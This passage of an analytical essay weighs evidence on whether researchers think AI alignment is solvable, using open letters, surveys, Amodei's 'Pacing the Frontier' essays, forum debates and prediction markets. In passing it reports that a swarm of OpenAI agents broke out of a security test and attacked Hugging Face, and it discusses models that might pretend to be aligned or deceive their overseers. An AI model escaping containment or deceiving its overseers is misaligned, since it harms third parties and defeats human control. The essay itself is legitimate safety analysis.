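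| Stephen Fry, actor | Superintelligence is by definition "a power that we could neither understand nor control" | Not solvable |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Superintelligence is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary | A solution might not be enough |

The number of signatures is no more informative, because it mixes AI researchers with religious leaders, actors and members of the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and FLI later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The researchers who signed do seem to believe that no broad consensus on safety exists yet, since otherwise the scientific condition for lifting the ban they request would already be met.

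FLI also published a poll of Americans, 64% of whom thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Unlike a letter, a poll counts the people who disagree. But FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% who supported today's unregulated development that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because people who didn't choose that answer may not hold the opposite view. It is the same mistake to assume that everyone who didn't sign a letter opposes it.

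### Employees who asked for the option to slow down

Only employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), so it comes much closer to a sample of practitioners. The word "alignment" does not appear in it, but the signatories warn that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that the world may need a way to "buy time" to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for this.

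The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports 1,134 signers at launch, and Simon Willison later found 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Jan Leike, one of the two former leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team. The other, Ilya Sutskever, also signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

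Unusually, there is a rough count of the people who didn't sign this letter. Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the calculation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
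| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| Together | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Dominitz and Manski's worst-case range for surveys applies here too. Everyone who "responds" to an open letter says yes, because signing is the only possible response. So m = 1, and the true share of supporters could be anywhere from the response rate to 100%, which for these three companies means from 4% to 100%. The employees presumably include many salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers may be well above 4%.

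The difference between the companies could reflect their employees' opinions or whether employees felt permitted to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing a letter their employer supports, and Anthropic's chief executive also signed this one.

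Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, calls its phrase about emerging risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He approves of the ambiguity because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose critique Mowshowitz quotes, likes the letter less. He thinks human security measures would be useless against a superintelligence that improves itself, and complains that mentioning them leaves readers "feeling like the problem is tractable to normal techniques". If he is right, readers may think the problem is tractable even though no signer has said so. Soares would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz prefers that wording too, but expects that the word "stop" would have put off many signers.

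Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately reported that the employees wanted tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary". Hadas Gold of CNN changed the request again, incorrectly writing that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

### Does wanting more time mean trusting the research?

As with AE Studio's result on pausing AI, a wish for more time is not enough to show that someone thinks alignment is tractable, because they may want the time for something other than research. Suppose Ines, the invented respondent who thinks the research works but is running late, gives researchers a 30% chance of solving alignment before superintelligence arrives, and 50% if they get two more years. Someone who thinks the problem is hopeless might say 1% in both cases, and someone who thinks it is nearly solved might say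 95% and 96%. If research were the only use for the time, only Ines would have much reason to ask for it.

But a slowdown could give governments time to prepare and companies time to secure their systems, and someone who expects catastrophe might want the extra years for their own sake. A slowdown could also become permanent. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed partly because the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary and just wants there to be a plan for it, which takes less conviction than asking for a delay.

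A signer at Google DeepMind who goes by Xerxes did connect the letter to alignment research. He says researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters", and that the world needs the option to slow down until they can. He evidently thinks this could change. The 1,300 others who signed the letter may not share his reasoning.

How much a signature reveals depends on who would be willing to sign. Suppose 70% of the employees at these companies consider superalignment tractable, and 80% of those would sign if asked, compared with 60% of the rest. Then the share of signers who consider it tractable is

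0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 76%

Learning that someone signed would only slightly raise the estimated probability that they believe alignment is tractable, from 70% to 76%. To raise it to 90%, people who believe this would have to be nearly four times as likely to sign as everyone else. Nobody has measured that ratio, and the organisers had good reason to keep it close to one because they wanted signatures from both groups.

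### Amodei's extra year or two

In the single-author essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He cites AI systems' increasing role in building their successors and an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei thinks that today's models are advanced enough for alignment researchers to learn from. If slowing down gained even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers spent it on alignment, he believes they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He says the models were then too weak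 to deceive or manipulate anyone in a serious way, and compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had likewise called alignment research premature.

Amodei claims directly that the research is tractable, but warns that at the present pace it won't be finished in time. His claim doesn't extend to superalignment, because he is talking about lowering a risk and his "gold mine of insight" is today's models, whose work people can mostly still check.

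Amodei (2026) is more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei's point in the first essay about better models to study is at least an argument that research has become easier, but it doesn't establish how much research remains.

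Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about that. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a slowdown even more than Amodei does, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. But it thinks making the risk very small would take *many* years, and doesn't believe people are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping in the research.

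Lifland also estimated how much time would be gained if companies followed Amodei's suggestion to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. In Lifland's model, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying out would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the waiting period is only one of Amodei's proposals. But two months is a sixth of a year, the shorter delay he hoped for. A person could agree with him about how useful a year of alignment research would be and still doubt that his plan would provide it.

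The heads of other companies responded much more briefly. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. They didn't endorse the essay's view of alignment research either. Altman's sentence is about speed, and Musk didn't specify which part of the essay he agreed with.

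### What survives joint drafting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The Report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that today's systems aren't capable enough for a full loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. Leike and Soares could both accept these statements, because they disagree about whether better methods will arrive in time and work for far more capable systems.

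*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with superintelligent systems. In the paper, an intelligence explosion means that AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. It has 22 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those from companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

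Much depends on what they call r, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. The estimates they cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

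Whether alignment would then be on track depends on whether alignment research speeds up as much as everything else. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems could accelerate safety research, but that people could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. They do not estimate in the main text which effect is larger. They describe the reliable use of AI systems for oversight as "an unsolved challenge", citing the International AI Safety Report, and list alignment research among the potential priorities for public support. Its inclusion in that list weakly suggests that they think alignment is tractable, since people rarely propose subsidising research they consider futile.

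Such caution is to be expected when many authors have to accept every sentence. Suppose each of the 22 can veto a sentence, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to it. The sentence then has about a 10% chance (0.9²²) of staying in, even though nine in ten authors would typically have accepted it. If adding "could" lowers each author's chance of objecting to 1%, the sentence's chance of staying in rises to about 80%. Real co-authors negotiate, and their objections aren't independent, so this only illustrates the pressure towards caution. But that pressure means the absence of "alignment is tractable" from a joint paper is no evidence that most of its authors doubt it.

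Dawn Song, one of the joint paper's 22 authors, was blunter on her own. She told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability is no longer enough (reported in 정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). Together with the joint paper, her statement means that people already depend on a kind of oversight that nobody knows how to make reliable.

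A list of research priorities can also avoid disputes by including something for everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, has chapters on assessing the risk of losing control and on verifying that a system works as specified. A researcher can agree that verification is a priority even if they think nobody could ever verify a superintelligence.

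Joint authors also choose one another. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun took no part in the intelligence explosion paper, but his absence doesn't show whether anyone asked him. An interview study from March 2026, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found researchers divided over whether such an explosion is possible. The 22 authors' agreement therefore doesn't show that the field agrees.

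OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued plans in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder have put their names to a paper that calls doing this reliably an unsolved problem.

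## Forum discussion and prediction markets

Forum users choose their own words, unlike people who sign a joint letter, so a thread can show what they mean by "solvable" and why they believe alignment is solvable. Threads don't measure how many researchers agree, because anyone can post and most researchers never do. Prediction markets produce a number, but most markets about alignment forecast whether a particular judge, such as OpenAI or Eliezer Yudkowsky, will declare the problem solved.

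### Why think people can do this at all?

Around autumn 2022, a self-described outsider asked on LessWrong why people in AI safety think humans can solve alignment. The asker suspected that every approach, beneath the jargon, amounted to working out human values exactly and writing them into a machine, which seemed hopeless. The date is inferred from the answers, which mention the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, but not ChatGPT, released that November.

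| Answer | What would count as success | Closest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| People learn human values without a formula for them, and deep learning is good at concepts nobody can define | An AI that learns values as well as people do | Tractable |
| Engineers can drop a requirement that proves impossible and ask for a different one | An AI that models people in the way they want it to | Tractable |
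| Nobody has to write down a complete code of values | An AI that accepts correction | Solvable, perhaps not in time |
| Whole cultures manage things that no individual understands | Much of society working on alignment | Solvable in principle |
| A 10% chance of probably saving the world is worth working for | Any solution | None |
| Researchers are vaguely hopeful, perhaps because people generally are | Nobody agrees on this | None |

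Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued that people who grow up in different cultures acquire different values, so they must learn much of what biology doesn't supply, and researchers can study how they learn it. He noted that Stable Diffusion learned to make art although nobody had settled what art is, and he saw no reason why values should be different. A reader asked what would stop such a system from reflecting on its values and choosing others, and how people could monitor something that out-thinks them at every step. Pope's argument is mainly about how a system acquires values, while the reader was asking what happens to those values once nobody can check them, which is closer to the problem of superalignment.

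In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope estimated the probability of doom at around 5%. Another self-described alignment researcher in the thread put it at about 50%, but still "definitely" considered alignment tractable. The two would therefore give the same answer on tractability despite a tenfold difference in P(doom). Part of their disagreement is about the goal. Pope would be satisfied with an AI that learns human values as well as humans do. The second researcher wanted one that understands those values better than humans do and can still use them as it improves itself, which requires answering some philosophical questions.

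The answer about correction rejects the asker's premise. Its writer said that the aim is a "corrigible" AI, which regards itself as unfinished, expects its programmers to have made mistakes, and asks before doing anything drastic. Even a perfect code of values would leave the problem of getting the system to adopt it. But the passage the writer quotes in support calls building a corrigible AI the "hard problem of corrigibility". Such an AI may be easier to achieve than a complete code of values, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to build one.

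The writer who mentioned a 10% chance suspected that many researchers work on alignment even though they consider it probably hopeless. If so, some specialists would tell a pollster that their own field is not tractable, and fewer would call it tractable than one might expect of people who chose to work in it. An extra researcher is useful only if she raises the 10%. Raising it to 10.01% would save an expected 800,000 lives in a world of eight billion people, so she could reasonably take the job while believing that the field will almost certainly fail.

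The writer who explained corrigibility also claimed that "most if not all researchers think alignment is a solvable problem", but that many fear there won't be enough time. The fear about time fits the AE Studio survey. The claim about solvability may well be true, but the writer gave no data for it, and none of the surveys covered it. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that researchers typically assert solvability confidently in one sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The post treats the claim as crucial because an alignment community makes no sense if alignment has no solution.

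The thread doesn't show how common the belief is. Both people who introduced themselves as alignment researchers called the problem tractable, but if only half of all researchers thought so, two chosen at random would still both say so a quarter of the time. These two also weren't chosen at random, since a thread about why people believe this mostly attracts people who do.

### A solvable problem that nobody is solving

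In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment is solvable and that the field is off track.

He counted about 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and about seven on the OpenAI team working on superhuman systems. He doubted that mathematical proofs would help with alignment, because deep learning has advanced almost entirely by experiment. He compared interpretability to doing particle physics in order to secure a nuclear reactor that starts in two hours. He thought the companies' plan to use AI to help supervise smarter AI came closest to being plausible, but was too improvised to be anyone's first choice.

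He thought the lack of success so far was almost no evidence that alignment is intractable, because the same effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. That is sound as far as it goes. Suppose someone is 70% confident that alignment is solvable, and thinks that a solvable problem would have had only a 2% chance of yielding to so small an effort. After seeing the effort fail, she should still be

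0.7 × 0.98 / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3) ≈ 69.6%

confident. But this only protects a belief that she already had. For positive evidence, Aschenbrenner relied on the field's turn towards experiments, such as a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human supervision, and on the many talented machine learning researchers who could still join.

One commenter agreed with about 80% of the post but rejected its central premise. The commenter argued that no AI could be aligned with all people, companies, countries and other animals, because their interests conflict, and that believing otherwise might even be dangerous because it encourages companies to press on. Another reader replied that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. A third expected that people would control several generations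 of AI, each controlling the next, but that the resulting machines would still care as little about human goals as people care about the goals of their fish ancestors.

These commenters are judging different projects. It may be impossible to build an AI that serves all sentient life even if it is possible to build one that does what its operators intend, and keeping either one faithful for a million years is harder still. If a survey had asked these commenters whether alignment is "solvable", one would have answered yes and two no, and the results would not have shown that they were judging different projects.

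### From trivial to impossible

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared diagram of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P vs. NP to impossible. P vs. NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The curves above the scale are Olah's sketch of the range of opinion and don't come from a poll. The curve for Anthropic peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near "impossible".

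In 2026, an Alignment Forum writer who had followed the field since 2009 tried to assign numbers to the scale, using language models' rough estimates of the person-years each project took.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 person-years over 200 years |
| Apollo, including the rocketry before it | 3.3–3.7 million over 69 years |
| P vs. NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, still unsolved |
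| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far, over 25 years |

Up to Apollo, the scale measures how much work a problem takes, but above that it measures how much the solution depends on an idea nobody has had yet, which government funding can't guarantee. P vs. NP, for example, is two marks above steam engine safety, although it has taken less work.

The writer guessed that alignment is 10–20% finished, and called that figure a gut feeling. With the middle estimate of 10,000 person-years of work so far, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. The full range of estimates gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000. Two language models gave ranges for the work so far that barely overlapped. If alignment is like P vs. NP, "10% finished" may be meaningless, because most of the work could turn out to be irrelevant.

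The same estimates suggest that the field isn't on track. The writer hoped for at least five years before AGI. The field has been growing by about 20% a year, and at that rate it will have done two and a half times as much work in five years, which would leave it between a quarter and half finished. Growth of 50% a year would bring it to between 40% and 80%. The writer holds the same combination of views as Aschenbrenner. Their P(doom) had at least halved, partly because language models turned out to understand what people mean.

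The post also argues that aligning a superintelligence may not need completely different methods. Many people understand that evolution gave them hormones that make them love their children, and they don't want to be cured of it. So a simple mechanism can keep motivating someone who fully understands it, perhaps even someone much cleverer. The writer admits a dangerous gap between this suggestion and a test on a superintelligence that might deceive or kill the people running it.

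Readers disagree about what Olah's scale measures. Evan Hubinger wrote that if alignment only requires training away faults that are easy to detect, "we are very much in the trivial/steam engine world", and that he doesn't expect failure there. A post in reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably die even then. It gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot survived to learn from his mistake, but the developers of a superintelligence might not if their methods worked on the previous model and failed on the new one.

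One commenter replied that having to succeed on the first attempt makes a problem difficult, so such a problem wouldn't belong at the steam engine mark. Another thought Hubinger meant a world with room for second attempts. A third took the scale to measure person-hours, however people spend them. The post's claim makes sense on that reading, because a problem could take only 20,000 person-years and still kill everyone who gets the last step wrong. It nearly contradicts itself on the other two readings. Two researchers could therefore both answer "steam engine" and expect opposite outcomes.

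In another reply, a commenter thought that most people working on alignment, themselves included, consider the risk of having AI systems do alignment research unacceptably high, but said this is very different from expecting the plan to fail more than half the time. A poll on whether the plan is acceptable could therefore get a nearly unanimous no, even from people who are divided on whether it will work.

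Anthropic has a simpler scale, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the Manifold prediction market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, users bet on which scenario the company will eventually endorse. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". Anthropic warns that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good results on present models can't be used to distinguish the two.

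### A toxic word and a friendly survey

In 2022, two forum writers described "safety" and "value alignment" as "generally toxic words" among machine learning researchers, who often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. A reader pointed out that respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had seemed quite favourable when asked whether Russell's argument points at an important problem. The writers replied that their description came mainly from one writer's years in the field, and suggested several reasons why the survey results differed from it.

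They noted that the survey was old. That explanation is less convincing now, because when AI Impacts asked the question again in 2023, 54% of respondents still called the problem at least very important.

They also said that calling an argument important is different from wanting people to work on existential risk now. This distinction explains much more, since over 60% of respondents in the same survey had rated the problem as a low priority for the present. A researcher could consider the argument important and still be dismissive of a talk on superintelligence without contradicting herself.

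The label "AI safety" may also matter, because a researcher can accept Russell's argument without identifying with the movement. The writers observed that "safety" was already becoming more respectable where people associated it with reliability. Gates' interviewees also preferred concrete problems to general philosophical arguments. An experiment could test the label's effect by describing the same research to two random groups, using the label with only one, but nobody seems to have run it.

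Non-response bias probably contributes, since people who find the subject embarrassing may not fill in a questionnaire about it. The gossip could also be wrong, because a few scornful colleagues are easy to remember. Alignment researchers mispredict one another's views, and a pollster could check whether machine learning researchers do the same by asking them AE Studio's paired questions.

The difference between the questions is the best-supported of these explanations because it rests on two answers from the same survey. This difference also limits what either source can show, since a researcher's contempt for a word or approval of an argument doesn't show whether she thinks alignment research would succeed.

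### Who writes and who votes

As with open letters, nobody counts the people who read a forum thread without commenting, and those who comment tend to have strong opinions or spare time.

Votes don't correct this. Suppose 100 readers vote on two opposing comments purely according to whether they agree, and 60 of them are on one side. One comment ends at +20 and the other at −20. A visitor sees one popular view and one rejected view, although 40 of the 100 readers hold the second. People who expect to be voted down may also keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Readers may also upvote a comment because it is clearly written or informative, so its score is hard to interpret.

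Many writers use pseudonyms, which lets employees speak freely but makes claims like "I'm an alignment researcher" impossible to check. The LessWrong participant who thought researchers don't know what they are hoping for admitted to knowing almost none of them personally, yet that guess looks the same on the page as Pope's account of his own reasons.

The same few people also turn up repeatedly. Hubinger's essay, the reply about steam engines and the attempt to count person-years all start from a single diagram by Olah. Aschenbrenner thanked Collin Burns for years of discussion, and Burns later became the first author of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". Treating each of these texts as an independent opinion would therefore overcount. The overlap doesn't weaken the arguments, because their merit doesn't depend on how many people hold them.

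### Betting on a verdict

Forecasters on Metaculus and traders on Manifold, who mostly use play money, have some incentive to be accurate, but someone has to decide the correct answer to each question.

The Metaculus user NMorrison (2023) wrote the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* and opened it on the day OpenAI announced its superalignment team. The question has a deadline of 30 June 2027, and OpenAI in effect judges its own success. In June 2026, the forecast was 1%, with 218 forecasters.

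The 1% is good evidence that OpenAI will miss its target, but poor evidence about what a sustained effort could achieve, because the company disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI's statements also don't suggest that an announcement is coming. The company writes in *AI progress and recommendations* that robustly aligning and controlling superintelligent systems "requires more technical work", and its chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would "continue to seek technical solutions".

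An announcement that alignment is solved wouldn't prove that it is. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts the problem as solved only if people avoid a takeover, keep access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and get a significant portion of those benefits from the dangerous systems. Nobody could confirm these conditions before building the systems.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align* covers the opposite announcement, and stood at 23% in July 2025 with 24 traders. After 2027, an official statement would count as a yes, as would an informal one from a senior leader that no other leader disputes. "We haven't solved it yet, but we're optimistic" would also count. If OpenAI stays silent or its leaders disagree until 2031, the answer is no. The other 77% therefore includes a large chance that OpenAI says nothing, and doesn't measure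 confidence that it will succeed.

Two other markets have already closed. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* had 108 traders, with Yudkowsky as the judge. One trader asked whether Yudkowsky would use his own view of the core challenges or OpenAI's, since one might call a problem technical and the other political. The market's creator chose Yudkowsky's view. The trader then wondered whether the answer was already no, because OpenAI was arguably working on the wrong problem.

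Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had 163 traders. Its creator was the judge and promised not to bet. A breakthrough had to be roughly as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. For example, detecting a language model that only pretends to be aligned and finding out when in training the pretense begins would have qualified.

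Both markets resolved NO in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team. Their rules counted a breakup as a failure, so the results reflect the company's reorganisation and are not evidence that the research failed.

In Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, the creator plans to ask three leading AI systems whether AI researchers and AIs have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Ten traders put the chance at 35%. The systems' verdict would be worthless if they weren't trustworthy, and the market is largely about whether they are. In another Manifold market, on why AGI might turn out well, traders give 6% to the answer that humanity delays AI and works desperately until it has solved alignment. The question assumes a good outcome, so the 6% is not the chance that alignment will be solved.

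A question's deadline can mislead readers as much as its judge. The 212 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* put the chance of a solution before "weak" AGI at 1%. The control problem covers alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do. The forecast was 10% in April 2022, according to the Metaculus essay *AI safety and timelines*, and a solution that arrives after AGI but before superintelligence counts as a no. People who expect human-level AI to do the aligning therefore count as pessimists, as they do under AE Studio's deadline. The fall in the forecast could mean that forecasters lost faith in the research, or that they now expect AGI sooner.

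Metaculus also asks what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient, a question that can be resolved only if someone runs the survey. The forecast was 23.6% in January 2025, with 14 forecasters, and 29.8% in March, with 25. It had risen to 40.6% by September, and in June 2026 it was 19.8%. Only two people joined between the last two readings, so the fall reflects the small number of forecasters more than any change in the outlook for alignment. Even 19.8% would be about twice the share of AE Studio's respondents who thought the field was on track in 2024, although the questions differ.
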